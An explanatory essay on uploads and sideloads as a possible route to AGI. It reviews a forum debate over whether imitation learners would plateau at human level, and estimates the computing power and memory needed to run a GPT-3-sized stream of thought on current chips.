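# Uploads and Sideloads as a Route to AGI, and the Computing Power They Would Need

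## What are uploads and sideloads, and how could either amount to AGI?

An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain from a detailed scan of it. A sideload is a model of a human mind that learns from what people say, write, do or think, without a brain scan. No one has uploaded a human being. Rough sideloads already exist, mostly as chatbots that hobbyists and small companies have built to talk like a particular person, living or dead. Much of the interest in both comes from people who hope to outlive their bodies. Both also matter because a model that could think as well as a person could do a person's job, and its owner could run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

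That would make it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in the practical sense of a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, such as writing software, drafting a contract, and figuring out why an experiment failed and what to try next. This definition doesn't require consciousness or depend on how the system came about, so a copied human mind qualifies as readily as a machine designed from scratch.

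### Three routes to AGI

The most literal route to AGI is to copy a brain. An accurate enough copy would have the brain's abilities, even if the engineer who made it didn't understand them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford University, lays out a roadmap for scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. An emulation has to reproduce the machinery that produces a person's behaviour, whereas a chatbot that tells somebody's jokes reproduces only the behaviour. The work draws on several kinds of neuroscience, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separately covers recording neurons in action, mapping their wiring and simulating the result. Nobody knows how much detail would be enough. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works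 on brain wiring at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

Another route is to copy people's behaviour. In imitation learning, a developer shows a system a record of what people did in many situations, has it predict the next action, and adjusts it whenever the prediction is wrong. Nothing inside the system has to resemble a neuron. Training data is plentiful because people leave enormous amounts of text, speech and decisions. The weakness is that a record of behaviour doesn't determine the mechanism that produced it, so two systems can match the same thousand recorded decisions and still differ on the next one.

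Developers can also build AI that doesn't copy any person. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. It started with only the rules, played against itself and was rewarded for winning. It beat the strongest programs of its day.

Developers first train today's chatbots to imitate people by predicting human-written text, then reward them for answers that people like or that a checker can confirm. So the difference between an imitator and an AI that copies nobody is one of degree. The more reward training a model gets, the less reason there is to assume that it thinks like the people whose text it learned from.

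### From a novel to a prompt

The word "sideload", in this sense, comes from fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010), an Iranian computer scientist named Nasim Golestani wants livelier characters for her company's virtual-reality game. She starts with a generic brain model that draws on scans of thousands of dead donors. Then she records a living person's brain activity in an MRI scanner and adjusts the generic model to better match the recordings. Her first success is a copy of the captain of Iran's football team, who replays matches in his head during the scans. The practical attraction, according to a review from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand, is that side-loading a set of skills takes less computing than uploading them.

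Egan's process uses a scanner but does not produce a full map of one person's wiring, so it falls somewhere between the present meanings of "upload" and "sideload".

Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the risks of AI, reused the word for a method that needs no scanner. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, define it as building a digital model of a living person and repeatedly improving it with that person's feedback. The model is built from text. The person writes down a few hundred core facts and ranks them by how well each one predicts behaviour, so age and mother tongue come near the top and the name of an old literature teacher comes far down. These facts go into the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers, along with general instructions for playing a human being. The instructions also tell the model to write out the character's private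 thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as replies. Less important memories go into a separate file that the model can search. The person then talks to the model, notes what seems wrong and corrects the files.

Turchin and Sitelew acknowledge that the idea of sideloading is older than the word. One of the forerunners they list is *Transhuman Space* (2003), a role-playing game setting in which governments and corporations model particular people from psychological profiles and biographical records. This is closer to Turchin's method than the scanning Egan describes.

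Turchin and Sitelew distinguish sideloading from uploading and from reconstruction from traces. Uploading needs a physical link to the brain, perhaps through implants, nanorobots or tomography, to read its connections and their strengths. The person only has to undergo the procedure. In reconstruction from traces, a future superintelligence would gather everything a person left behind and work backwards to the mind that produced it. People can help while they are alive by keeping good records. Sideloading requires a living, willing person to supply the facts and judge the copy, but it doesn't require a brain link or a superintelligence. Turchin and Sitelew regard that judging as the main source of the copy's quality.

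They also hold that all three methods must, in theory, converge on models that behave alike. That may be true with unlimited data, but a finite diary is consistent with many possible minds. They count worms and flies as already uploaded, which overstates the progress. Davy Deng, a Harvard-MIT doctoral student whom the McGovern Institute also interviewed, points out that scientists have the complete wiring diagram of one small worm and still cannot emulate its brain activity.

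The broader meaning of "sideload", any model of a human mind that learns from human output, is more useful for thinking about AGI than Turchin's. It includes models that learn from thousands of people at once and models of people who never gave feedback. One kind, the stream-of-consciousness model, generates a text of its thoughts token by token and acts on them. Turchin's project page, *OpenSideloading* (2025), describes a similar idea, the "thoughtbot", as a step beyond chatbots that talk like a person and "actbots" that predict what the person would do. Its list of possible uses includes virtual research institutions staffed by many sideloads.

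### Language models, and GPT-3 as a yardstick

Turchin's sideloads run on language models, and so would the stream-of-consciousness model just described. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, typically three to five characters in English. To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

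The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside it, often many billions of them. During training, a developer feeds the model a huge body of text, has it predict each token from the ones before, and adjusts the parameters after every batch to make the right token a little more probable. When the trained model is run to produce text, its parameters stay fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from what it reads or writes. It can draw only on its parameters and the text in its context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once.

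GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and a context window of 2,048 tokens. That window holds about 1,500 English words, or ten minutes of ordinary speech. The model can't use earlier text unless someone feeds it back in. Prompt-based sideloading therefore had to wait for larger windows. In Turchin's forum version of *Sideloading* (2024), the file of facts about himself runs to about 300,000 tokens, and his diaries and other long-term memories to about 800,000 more. GPT-3's window could have held less than one per cent of the facts file at a time. By the summer of 2024, the window of Google's Gemini could hold two million tokens.

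GPT-3 is old and weak by current standards, but it is a useful yardstick because its size is public and a much-discussed forum estimate used it. Soon after its release, a commenter suggested that a model with a human-like stream of thought might need only about as much computing power to run as GPT-3. Checking a claim like that requires a few units of measurement.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure the total work a computation requires, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measure how fast a computer does it. H100-equivalents express the computing power of any collection of hardware as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (a million billion operations per second) in the kind of arithmetic that language models usually need, though real programs run well below that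 peak.

Running a model like GPT-3 takes roughly two FLOP for each parameter and each token, one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 175 billion = 350 billion FLOP per token

Training takes about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

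One H100 running at its peak speed would need about ten years to do that much arithmetic, and a thousand would need about four days. The finished model could write about 900 billion tokens with the same amount of arithmetic. Training takes far more arithmetic than writing a single token, but the developer only does it once.

The computing power needed to run a model depends on its size and hardly at all on the quality of its output. GPT-3 uses the same 350 billion FLOP for a token in a brilliant proof as for a token of nonsense. This matters for sideloads because if a better training method could get human-like thought out of a model of GPT-3's size, that model would still need only GPT-3's computing power per token. The arithmetic doesn't show whether any method could do so.

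H100-equivalents also leave out memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80. Even one slow copy would have to be compressed or spread over several chips.

### Copying a person and doing a person's work

A copy of a mind can succeed by closely matching a particular person or by being able to do a person's work. Discussions of uploads and sideloads often switch between these standards, but a route to AGI only has to meet the second.

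Egan's novel *Zendegi* illustrates the difference between reproducing an ability and copying a particular individual. Early in the book, Nasim simulates the part of a finch's brain that produces song. The simulated brain waves match no recording of an actual bird, but they fall within the normal range for finches, and a colleague who hears the song thinks somebody has taken a real bird out of the animal house. According to the review in Strange Horizons, her copy of a footballer has his motor skills but not his personality, partly because his contract excludes it and partly because the technology could not manage it. The motor skills are enough for the customers, who want to play football with him.

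A sideload might also capture a person's memories and personality well enough to keep their family company, but lack the skill to do their job. The main character of Egan's later story *Uncanny Valley* (2017) is a sideload of a dead television writer. He has the old man's childhood memories, his wit and his grief for his husband, and he puts the resemblance at 70 per cent by some measures. But his first three attempts at a new script fail.

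The distinction seldom comes up with uploads, because an accurate enough copy of a mathematician's brain should also have the mathematician's skill at mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom still list the achievements separately. In their scheme, an individual brain emulation shows activity characteristic of one particular brain, closer to the original than to any other. They have separate categories for an emulation that has experiences, one that continues the original person's existence, and one that can fill a social role, such as an ordinary job, which is all an employer would need.

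Likeness to the original person and the ability to do useful work are separate standards for a sideload, and in practice they need different tests. A funding proposal on Manifund, *Sideloading creating human mind model to automatically evaluate AI decisions*, would measure fidelity by giving the sideload and the original person new questions of judgment and counting how often they agree. This is a sensible test of likeness, but it doesn't measure whether either one's answers are right. Ability to work could be tested by giving the sideload a job and grading the result, which doesn't require the original person.

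A sideload that does well at work may be poor evidence about copied minds. Turchin and Sitelew distinguish the sideload, meaning the personality, from the underlying AI that computes it, and they observe that the AI may know far more than the person does. If a sideload of a novelist writes good software, the skill probably comes from the underlying language model. The Manifund proposal acknowledges that a sideload may also fall back on its base model's habits in unfamiliar situations. So a useful sideload might be a kind of AGI while owing very little to the person it is modeled on.

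Egan's novel contains an objection to all this. Martin, a journalist dying of cancer, has Nasim make a copy of him to help raise his son, then tests it by entering the game disguised as the boy. The copy overreacts to some misbehaviour, and Martin is appalled. The book ends on the line "If you want to make it human, make it whole." The blogger Wyrd Smythe (2022), in *Egan: Zendegi*, takes this to mean that every part of a brain matters, so a partial copy will not do. The plot of a novel is not evidence about engineering, and Martin wanted a copy that could act as a father, which is a very strict test of fidelity. But the worry applies in part to AGI, which has to handle most intellectual work. Much of that work depends on judgment, on noticing when a plan has gone wrong and on keeping hold of a purpose for weeks. A developer who copied skills one at a time, as Nasim copied football, might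 end up with systems that excel at separate tasks but cannot run a project.

Judging the result by the work it can do removes the need for a complete record of any one person. Misremembering a schoolteacher would spoil a copy made as a memorial, but it wouldn't matter in one made to do accounting. A developer who wants a worker can pool the writing, speech and recorded decisions of thousands of people, fill gaps in one person's knowledge with another's, and accept a result that resembles none of them.

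## Where does the GPT-3 estimate come from, and what does it claim?

The GPT-3 estimate comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The thread is about this kind of worker, an imitation that can do people's jobs no matter whom it resembles. Vanessa Kosoy started it on her shortform, a page for ideas too brief or rough for a full essay. When Filan (2021) interviewed her for the podcast AXRP, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and had come to the field from a long career in software. Most of the thread is an argument between Kosoy and one commenter, who eventually offered the estimate.

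### The imitation plateau

Kosoy began with a scenario she had not seen anyone discuss. Imitation learning might bring AI close to human intelligence while developers still lacked some of the ideas needed to build general intelligence directly. Automation would spread as employers used the imitators, but the imitators would not become much more intelligent than people. She called this an imitation plateau. It would end when somebody found the missing ideas, perhaps with the imitators' help, and superhuman AI might then follow quickly. Her example of an imitation learner was "GPT-n", some later model in the GPT series.

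Imitators on the plateau could still outdo the people they copied in a few ways. Their owner could run them faster than a human thinks, smooth out the random lapses in human behaviour, and choose the starting conditions, such as always simulating a person on a good day. An office full of such workers would be very productive, but a good human office could eventually have had all the same ideas.

Another participant argued for a similar plateau by comparing GPT-n to a giant lookup table, an imaginary machine that stores an answer to every question. On this view, a language model fills the gaps between answers that people have already written, none of which came from a superintelligence. This argument is weaker than Kosoy's because combining known answers can produce one that nobody had thought of, and developers can train a model on more than human writing.

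### Why a mind might be easier to learn than the world

Kosoy's own argument draws on learning theory. A learning algorithm starts with a set of hypotheses about the process that generates its data. The problem is realizable if the true process is among those hypotheses, and non-realizable if it isn't. According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's research, a learner that assigns each hypothesis a starting probability must give the true one a probability above zero for the problem to be realizable.

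The same introduction illustrates the difference with coin flips. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After seeing *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If the coin has a fixed bias, this number converges on it. But suppose the results come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, so the learner puts the chance of another head at 22/33, or two in three. The next 32 flips are all tails. The learner slowly lowers its estimate, but then an even longer run of heads begins. More data never fixes this, because no hypothesis about a fixed bias describes the blocks. Some mismatches do less harm. If heads and tails alternate, for example, the learner settles on one half, which is the best its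 hypotheses allow.

Kosoy told Filan that the world is far too complex for any learner to represent. A learner has to be able to work with all its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler than the learner, but the world includes the learner and everything else. A human mind is much smaller than the world, so a learner with enough computing power could represent one, or at least come close enough that the remaining errors would look like random noise.

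People can also act sensibly in a world they can't represent. An algorithm that does well only on realizable problems could therefore gain that ability by learning to imitate a person.

A betting game from the same introduction shows what is at stake. A questioner asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He regards each question as a fifty-fifty guess, so he expects to gain five cents a round. But the questioner knows the answers, can predict Bob's replies, and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so his real expectation is

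¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475

A human player would probably walk away after losing a few rounds, without knowing how the questioner did it. A model that had learned to imitate that player would also walk away, without needing a theory of the questioner.

Bob's trouble also suggests what a missing ingredient might be. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Alex Appel and Kosoy (posting as Diffractor and Vanessa), describes a mathematical framework for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Such an agent can make definite predictions about some features of the world and leave the rest open. It chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, which in the betting game is declining to play.

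Kosoy wrote that literally emulating a brain would still take a formidable amount of computing. She hoped imitation would work in intermediate cases, where a rough copy is good enough in practice. Her argument gives a reason to expect that a mind is easier to learn than the world, but it doesn't include an estimate of how large the learner must be.

### Uploads under another name

The commenter replied that having such imitators would be much like having uploads before any other kind of AGI. People on the forum had already imagined uses for uploads, such as running a whole city of them as a single organisation. The commenter expected such schemes, which rely on amplification and distillation, to soon take imitators past the human level.

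Amplification means using many runs of a model, or longer ones, to get better work than a single run produces. Distillation means training a model that needs less computing power to reproduce the results. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of a training scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates both with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search uses those suggestions to look many moves ahead, which takes longer but leads to better choices. DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would choose, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle.

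Christiano's scheme applies the same cycle to work in general. In the summary's example, a person trains a model to imitate how they would act as a personal assistant. The model has no new abilities, but it is fast and can be copied many times. The person gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and a third the client's budget, then combines the results to make better decisions than they could alone. The next model learns to reproduce the combined work of the person and the copies. OpenAI has described a version that starts with small tasks and moves to larger ones. People break a slightly larger task into pieces that the existing model can solve, and the combined solutions become training data for a model that does the larger task directly.

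Kosoy accepted the comparison with uploads and, borrowing from Egan, suggested calling the imitators "sideloads", some years before Turchin took up the word. But she doubted that distillation would work, because a team of copies is more complex than a single copy. A learner just large enough to represent one mind may be too small to represent the team, which would make the problem non-realizable again. A developer could use a larger learner, but Kosoy thought this would be no better than using the extra computing power to run the original sideload faster.

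The strength of her doubt depends on whether a learner has to be more complex than what it learns. A reader of the introduction to her research offered a counterexample. A learner is shown networks of points and lines, and each network comes with a number. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no joins. Both are very hard to compute for big networks. But the learner can find out which rule applies by asking about one network of *n* points that are all joined to one another, because the answer will be *n* under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied that such cases are contrived. The example is little help for distillation anyway, because a distilled model has to do the team's work, and recognising which rule the team follows would not enable it to do that.

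AlphaGo Zero is better evidence against Kosoy. Its network was far too small to carry out the whole search internally, but it learned to guess the results well enough to improve over many rounds. This shows only that distillation can work when the results can be approximated with much less computation. Every game of Go also ends with a winner, which provides a check on the network's play that a team of sideloads drafting a research plan would not have. The summary of Christiano's scheme adds a strong assumption that at least some people, given unlimited time, memory and assistants, could solve any problem that any intelligence could.

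### Babblers as teachers

The commenter thought that the data was the main limit on imitation. Text on the internet records the results of thinking but leaves out most of the slow steps. A page might state that 347 × 26 = 9,022 without showing the working, so a model trained on it has to infer the method. A model can learn the method more directly from text that shows 347 × 20, then 347 × 6, then their sum. A better dataset would include written-out reasoning and summaries of it, and leave out the nonsense. The commenter noted that GPT-3 could already do a little of this cleanup when asked to play the physicist Richard Feynman.

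A more ambitious claim lay behind this. The commenter argued that any algorithm can be written out as a habit of thought, if necessary in the tiny mechanical steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A model can learn whatever habits appear in its training data, and if a habit is simple enough to summarise, the model can learn a shorter version. The commenter guessed that all the faculties AGI needs could be written as a text of thoughts, and that existing methods could learn them easily. Those methods need a great many examples, however, and the commenter thought a large enough dataset was still missing. The point about algorithms is sound, but it doesn't establish the guess, because a written procedure for a skill may exist in principle even if nobody can produce it. Experienced scientists, for example, recognise a promising idea quickly and often can't say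 how.

The commenter's answer was to have language models write the dataset. The thread's participants used "babblers" to mean models that produce fluent, near-human text without dependable reasoning, a description that fitted GPT-3 fairly well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones and that it could do three-digit arithmetic, but that it struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. The commenter proposed that somewhat better babblers write records of explicit thought and that developers train new models on them, which could then write better records. The commenter expected the resulting "amplified babblers" to be AGIs.

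Kosoy saw no strong reason to think that this path would reach superintelligence. Running a stream of thought faster takes proportionally more computing power, whereas a different algorithm might produce a far better stream with the same amount. She also pointed out that an imitator cannot tell which features of a thought advance the goal and which are only a matter of phrasing, so it has to learn both, which could be much harder than achieving the goal. This is a serious problem for pure imitation, but rewarding a model for answers that work, as developers now do after the imitation stage, gives it some of the information that Kosoy said was missing.

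### How long a plateau could last

The commenter then separated two claims that had been conflated. The first was that babblers would lead to human-level AGI through better datasets. The second was that superintelligence would follow for the same reasons people expected it to follow from uploads, chiefly that large numbers of fast minds would speed up technology, including machine learning. The commenter expected amplified babblers to be more capable than ordinary uploads, like people with an implausibly good education, very high IQs and excellent coordination.

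The commenter argued that a plateau would last only if hardware was too scarce to run the new minds faster than humans and the minds remained less effective than very clever people. Otherwise, they would speed up the research that ended the plateau. Its length therefore depended on compute overhang, which means having enough hardware, when a kind of mind first becomes possible, to run many copies or run them fast. The commenter thought this mattered more than whether imitators lacked some ingredient of human intelligence.

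Kosoy conceded that the plateau might be quite short and that overhang was the major factor. But she argued that missing ingredients affect the overhang, because a mind without them may need far more computing power to reach superintelligence than one that has them all. Sideloads might take years to accelerate progress noticeably, while an AGI built on the right principles might improve itself very abruptly.

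In a later edit she conceded further that whoever could train the first human-level imitator could probably run it considerably faster than a human thinks, because training usually takes much more computing than running a model. GPT-3 could write 900 billion tokens with the amount of arithmetic used to train it, which supports part of this claim. But a developer gets that output most easily by running many copies in parallel. A single line of thought has to produce its tokens in order, and extra chips can speed it up only by a limited amount.

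### The estimate and its conditions

The commenter agreed with Kosoy about the compute needed for training, and added that GPT-3 "seems to me like a good estimate" of the compute needed to run stream-of-consciousness sideloads made by imitation learning.

The GPT-3 estimate is an informal judgment in a forum comment, with no calculation. The commenter gives no figure for the speed of human thought in tokens, the number of operations per token or the number of chips available. The commenter also doesn't explain why the right size would be GPT-3's rather than ten times larger or smaller. GPT-3 was an obvious model to pick at the time. According to Brown and colleagues, it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all of its parameters for every token.

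The estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a sideload. It doesn't imply that GPT-3 was one, or that its training data could have produced one.

The commenter's estimate also assumes that learning happens in batches, on datasets "carefully prepared by non-learning sideloads", so that the computing power needed for learning matters less. A non-learning sideload keeps its parameters fixed while it runs, as GPT-3 does. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could use an unfamiliar word correctly after seeing one definition in its prompt, but lasting improvement would have to come from periodic retraining. Sideloads would prepare a body of text, developers would train a new version on it, and every copy of that version would benefit. The more copies there are, the less computing power the training adds per copy.

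People learn as they work, so an engineer in the fourth week of a difficult project constantly uses things she didn't understand in the first. A non-learning sideload would have to keep such knowledge in notes short enough to fit in its context window, or wait for the next round of training. If the work required each copy to keep changing its own parameters, the copies could no longer share a single training run, and the computing power needed to run GPT-3 would be too low an estimate.

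With its unstated steps filled in, the commenter's argument goes as follows:

1. The thinking that general intelligence requires can take the form of text, produced one token after another.
2. A model that costs about as much to run as GPT-3 could produce such text at a human level, given the right training data.
3. Sideloads need not learn while they run, because developers can retrain them in batches on data that other sideloads have prepared.
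4. There is already enough hardware to run models of this cost in large numbers or at high speed.
5. Preparing the data is itself a job, so babblers good enough to automate other human jobs will soon be able to do it.
6. Training on that data will turn competent babblers into similarly competent AGIs without a long delay.

The conclusion is that AGIs able to speed up technological progress would arrive shortly after babblers began to automate work, and that the hardware for them would already be in place.

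Premise 2 is the estimate itself, and its only support in the thread is the commenter's impression. Kosoy's point about realizability doesn't support the estimate, because Kosoy claims only that some sufficiently large learner could represent a mind. Premise 4 also depends on the estimate, because the commenter infers the overhang from GPT-3's cost without counting any hardware.

Premise 5 is weaker than it looks, because jobs differ enormously in difficulty. A babbler might answer customers' emails for years before it could write a reliable account of how to design an experiment. AGI would follow soon after automation only if preparing the data were one of the easier jobs.

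The commenter said a plateau could still last for years, because sideloads might need more computing power than they seemed to, or because turning competent babblers into equally competent AGIs might be hard and slow to solve. In reply, Kosoy added a third possibility, a shortage of suitable training data.

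## How much computing power does a stream of thought need?

The calculation missing from the thread can start from GPT-3's published dimensions, an assumed speed of thought and the specifications of the H100 chip.

### One stream's arithmetic

The figure of 350 billion FLOP per token for GPT-3 excludes the computation needed to compare the new token with earlier ones, but that computation adds less than 3 per cent in such a short window.

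The speed of thought is harder to pin down. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens a second. Thinking in words can go faster, and people often think in fragments, so inner speech is hard to time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough count from a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed. That implies 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second for a person. The sums here assume 5 tokens a second, or 225 words a minute:

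5 × 350 billion = 1.75 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s

This is less than 0.2 per cent of an H100's peak, and even at 13 tokens a second the share stays under half a per cent. One H100 can't run even a single stream of thought, because the model doesn't fit in its memory. If arithmetic were the only constraint, the chip could run about 570 streams at once at the lower rate.

### Memory runs out first

Suppose a developer spreads GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of parameters over a server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. That leaves 290 gigabytes for the streams.

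Each stream needs memory of its own because of attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text. In every layer of the model, each token leaves behind two lists of numbers, a key and a value. A new token produces a query, and the model compares the query with all the earlier keys to decide how much of each value to blend in. Working out the old keys and values again for every new token would waste a great deal of arithmetic, so the software keeps them in a store called the KV cache. Brown and colleagues list 96 layers for GPT-3, each 12,288 numbers wide, so one token adds

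2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes

A full window of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 gigabytes, so the server has room for 30 streams.

Memory also sets the speed. To write the next token of every stream, the chips have to move all the parameters and all the caches from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second at best, and eight can move 26.8. On a full server each step therefore takes

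640 GB ÷ 26.8 TB/s ≈ 24 milliseconds

Each stream gets about 42 tokens a second, more than eight times the assumed human pace. Even at that speed, the 30 streams together use less than 6 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity.

Running fewer streams doesn't make each one much faster. One stream alone could reach only about 75 tokens a second, because the chips still have to read all 350 gigabytes of parameters for each token. A common way round this is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the best versions generate text about three times as fast.

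Without that trick, the full server generates about 4.5 million tokens an hour, or 250 hours of thought at the assumed pace. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of thought costs about 6 cents. Rents have lately been higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. At those prices, an hour of thought would cost 9 or 11 cents.

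Real servers are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its own theoretical model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese language model, on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 30 per cent of their theoretical memory speed and lost another 5 milliseconds at every step. With the same losses, the GPT-3 server would take about 85 milliseconds a step, so each stream would write about 12 tokens a second. At $2.74 per chip-hour, an hour of thought would cost about 31 cents.

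The table shows how these results change with the assumed speed of thought.

| Speed of thought | Tokens per second | Share of one H100's peak arithmetic | Time to fill GPT-3's window | Cost per hour, with realistic losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words a minute (speech) | 3.3 | 0.12% | 10 minutes | 21 cents |
| 225 words a minute | 5 | 0.18% | 7 minutes | 31 cents |
| 380 words a minute | 8.3 | 0.29% | 4 minutes | 52 cents |
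| 600 words a minute | 13 | 0.47% | under 3 minutes | 82 cents |

At the fastest of these speeds, the streams on a full server would run slightly slower than a person thinks.

The low cost depends on the commenter's condition that sideloads don't learn while they run. All 30 streams use the same parameters, so the chips read them once per step for all of them. If each copy changed its own parameters as it worked, it would need its own 350 gigabytes, and so at least five H100s. An hour of thought would then cost about $1.50 instead of 9 cents, even if the hardware were ideal and the copy ran at nine times human pace to keep its chips busy. A developer could reduce this cost by freezing the main parameters and giving each copy a small extra set to adjust. Nobody knows how much of what a person learns on the job would fit into such a set.

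### From seven minutes to a whole day

Seven minutes of thought is too little for most work. A person who is awake for 16 hours and thinks at five tokens a second gets through 288,000 tokens a day. In GPT-3's design, the cache for that day would take about 1.4 terabytes, four times as much as the model itself, and each stream would need 17 H100s just to hold it. By the end of the day, each new token would also take about five times as much arithmetic as in the morning, because the model would have to compare it with all the day's earlier tokens. So the estimate fails for GPT-3's exact design if the worker has to remember the whole day.

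Later designs store much less data per token. One, multi-head latent attention, stores a single compressed list of numbers for each token in each layer instead of the full keys and values. When the model writes, it makes its comparisons directly on the compressed lists. This takes three or four times as much arithmetic for attention, but the chips have much less data to move. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, which uses this design, come to about 35 kilobytes per token, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's 4.7 megabytes.

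*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a much smaller cache. Groups of layers share one cache of the distant text. It holds compressed entries at four bits per number, and the model uses only the most relevant entries for each new token. Every layer also attends to a short stretch of the most recent text, which takes a fixed amount of memory however long the text is. The long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, about 5,300 times less than GPT-3's.

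A full day of thought would fit in 256 megabytes of that cache. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter. The model can take in at most a million tokens, which is 56 hours of thought at the assumed pace, or three and a half waking days.

Memory figures don't measure how well a model uses what it has stored. A model that looks at only a selection of its past may miss an important line. Even if it can hold three days of notes, it may lose track of a plan on the first day.

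### What the training hardware could run afterwards

The commenter also claimed that the hardware for sideloads would already exist when the first ones appeared. One way to check is to ask how much thought a developer could get from the arithmetic that went into training. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, training takes about 6*ND* FLOP and writing takes 2*N* per token, so the arithmetic of one training run could write

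6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The size of the model cancels out, and the result for GPT-3 is 900 billion tokens, or about 5,700 years of continuous thought. The formula for training closely matches published figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3, and *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the same amount in another unit.

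But 5,700 years is far too high, again because of memory. During training, the chips process many tokens in parallel, which can keep their arithmetic circuits fairly busy, but during writing most of those circuits sit idle while the chips wait for data from memory. Suppose a thousand H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, train a copy of GPT-3 in about nine days. In the next nine days, with the realistic losses above, they could write about 35 billion tokens, or 220 years of thought. That is 4 per cent of the simple estimate, but still enough for 3,750 streams running at more than twice the assumed human pace.

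Developers now train on far more text, so the potential overhang has grown. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. By the simple formula, the computation used in that stage would be enough to generate 135 trillion tokens, or about 850,000 years of thought, before any correction for memory.

### Do models this cheap do the work now?

The estimate concerns what a better-trained model could do if it took about as much computing power to run as GPT-3, so running GPT-3 wouldn't test it. By 2026 there are models that can be used to test it.

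V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of each layer consists of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. It has 552 billion main parameters but uses 16 billion to write a token and 8 billion to read one. Writing a token takes about 32 billion FLOP, one eleventh of what GPT-3 uses.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the model completed 90.6 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, it solved 74.2 per cent, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester, Artificial Analysis, scores an October update 45 on an index of ten evaluations in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. That is the second-highest score among 121 large models whose parameters anyone can download, where the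 median is 19.

The model does worse on tasks that need expert knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes such tasks, it completed 31.2 per cent, against 51.8 for Opus 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 36.8 without tools, against 56.3 for Opus 5. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges the gap on scientific tasks but also claims that the model can complete over 95 per cent of real-world tasks, which is hard to believe given those results. Parameters store knowledge as well as skill, so it isn't surprising that a model with fewer parameters falls behind first on specialist work.

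Companies don't publish the sizes of the strongest proprietary models. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token. GPT-3 used 175 billion, near the middle of that range. Smaller models have kept catching up with larger ones. Before its final stages of training, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash roughly matched the company's earlier V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding while using a quarter as many parameters per token. DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and moving its users to V4.1-Flash.

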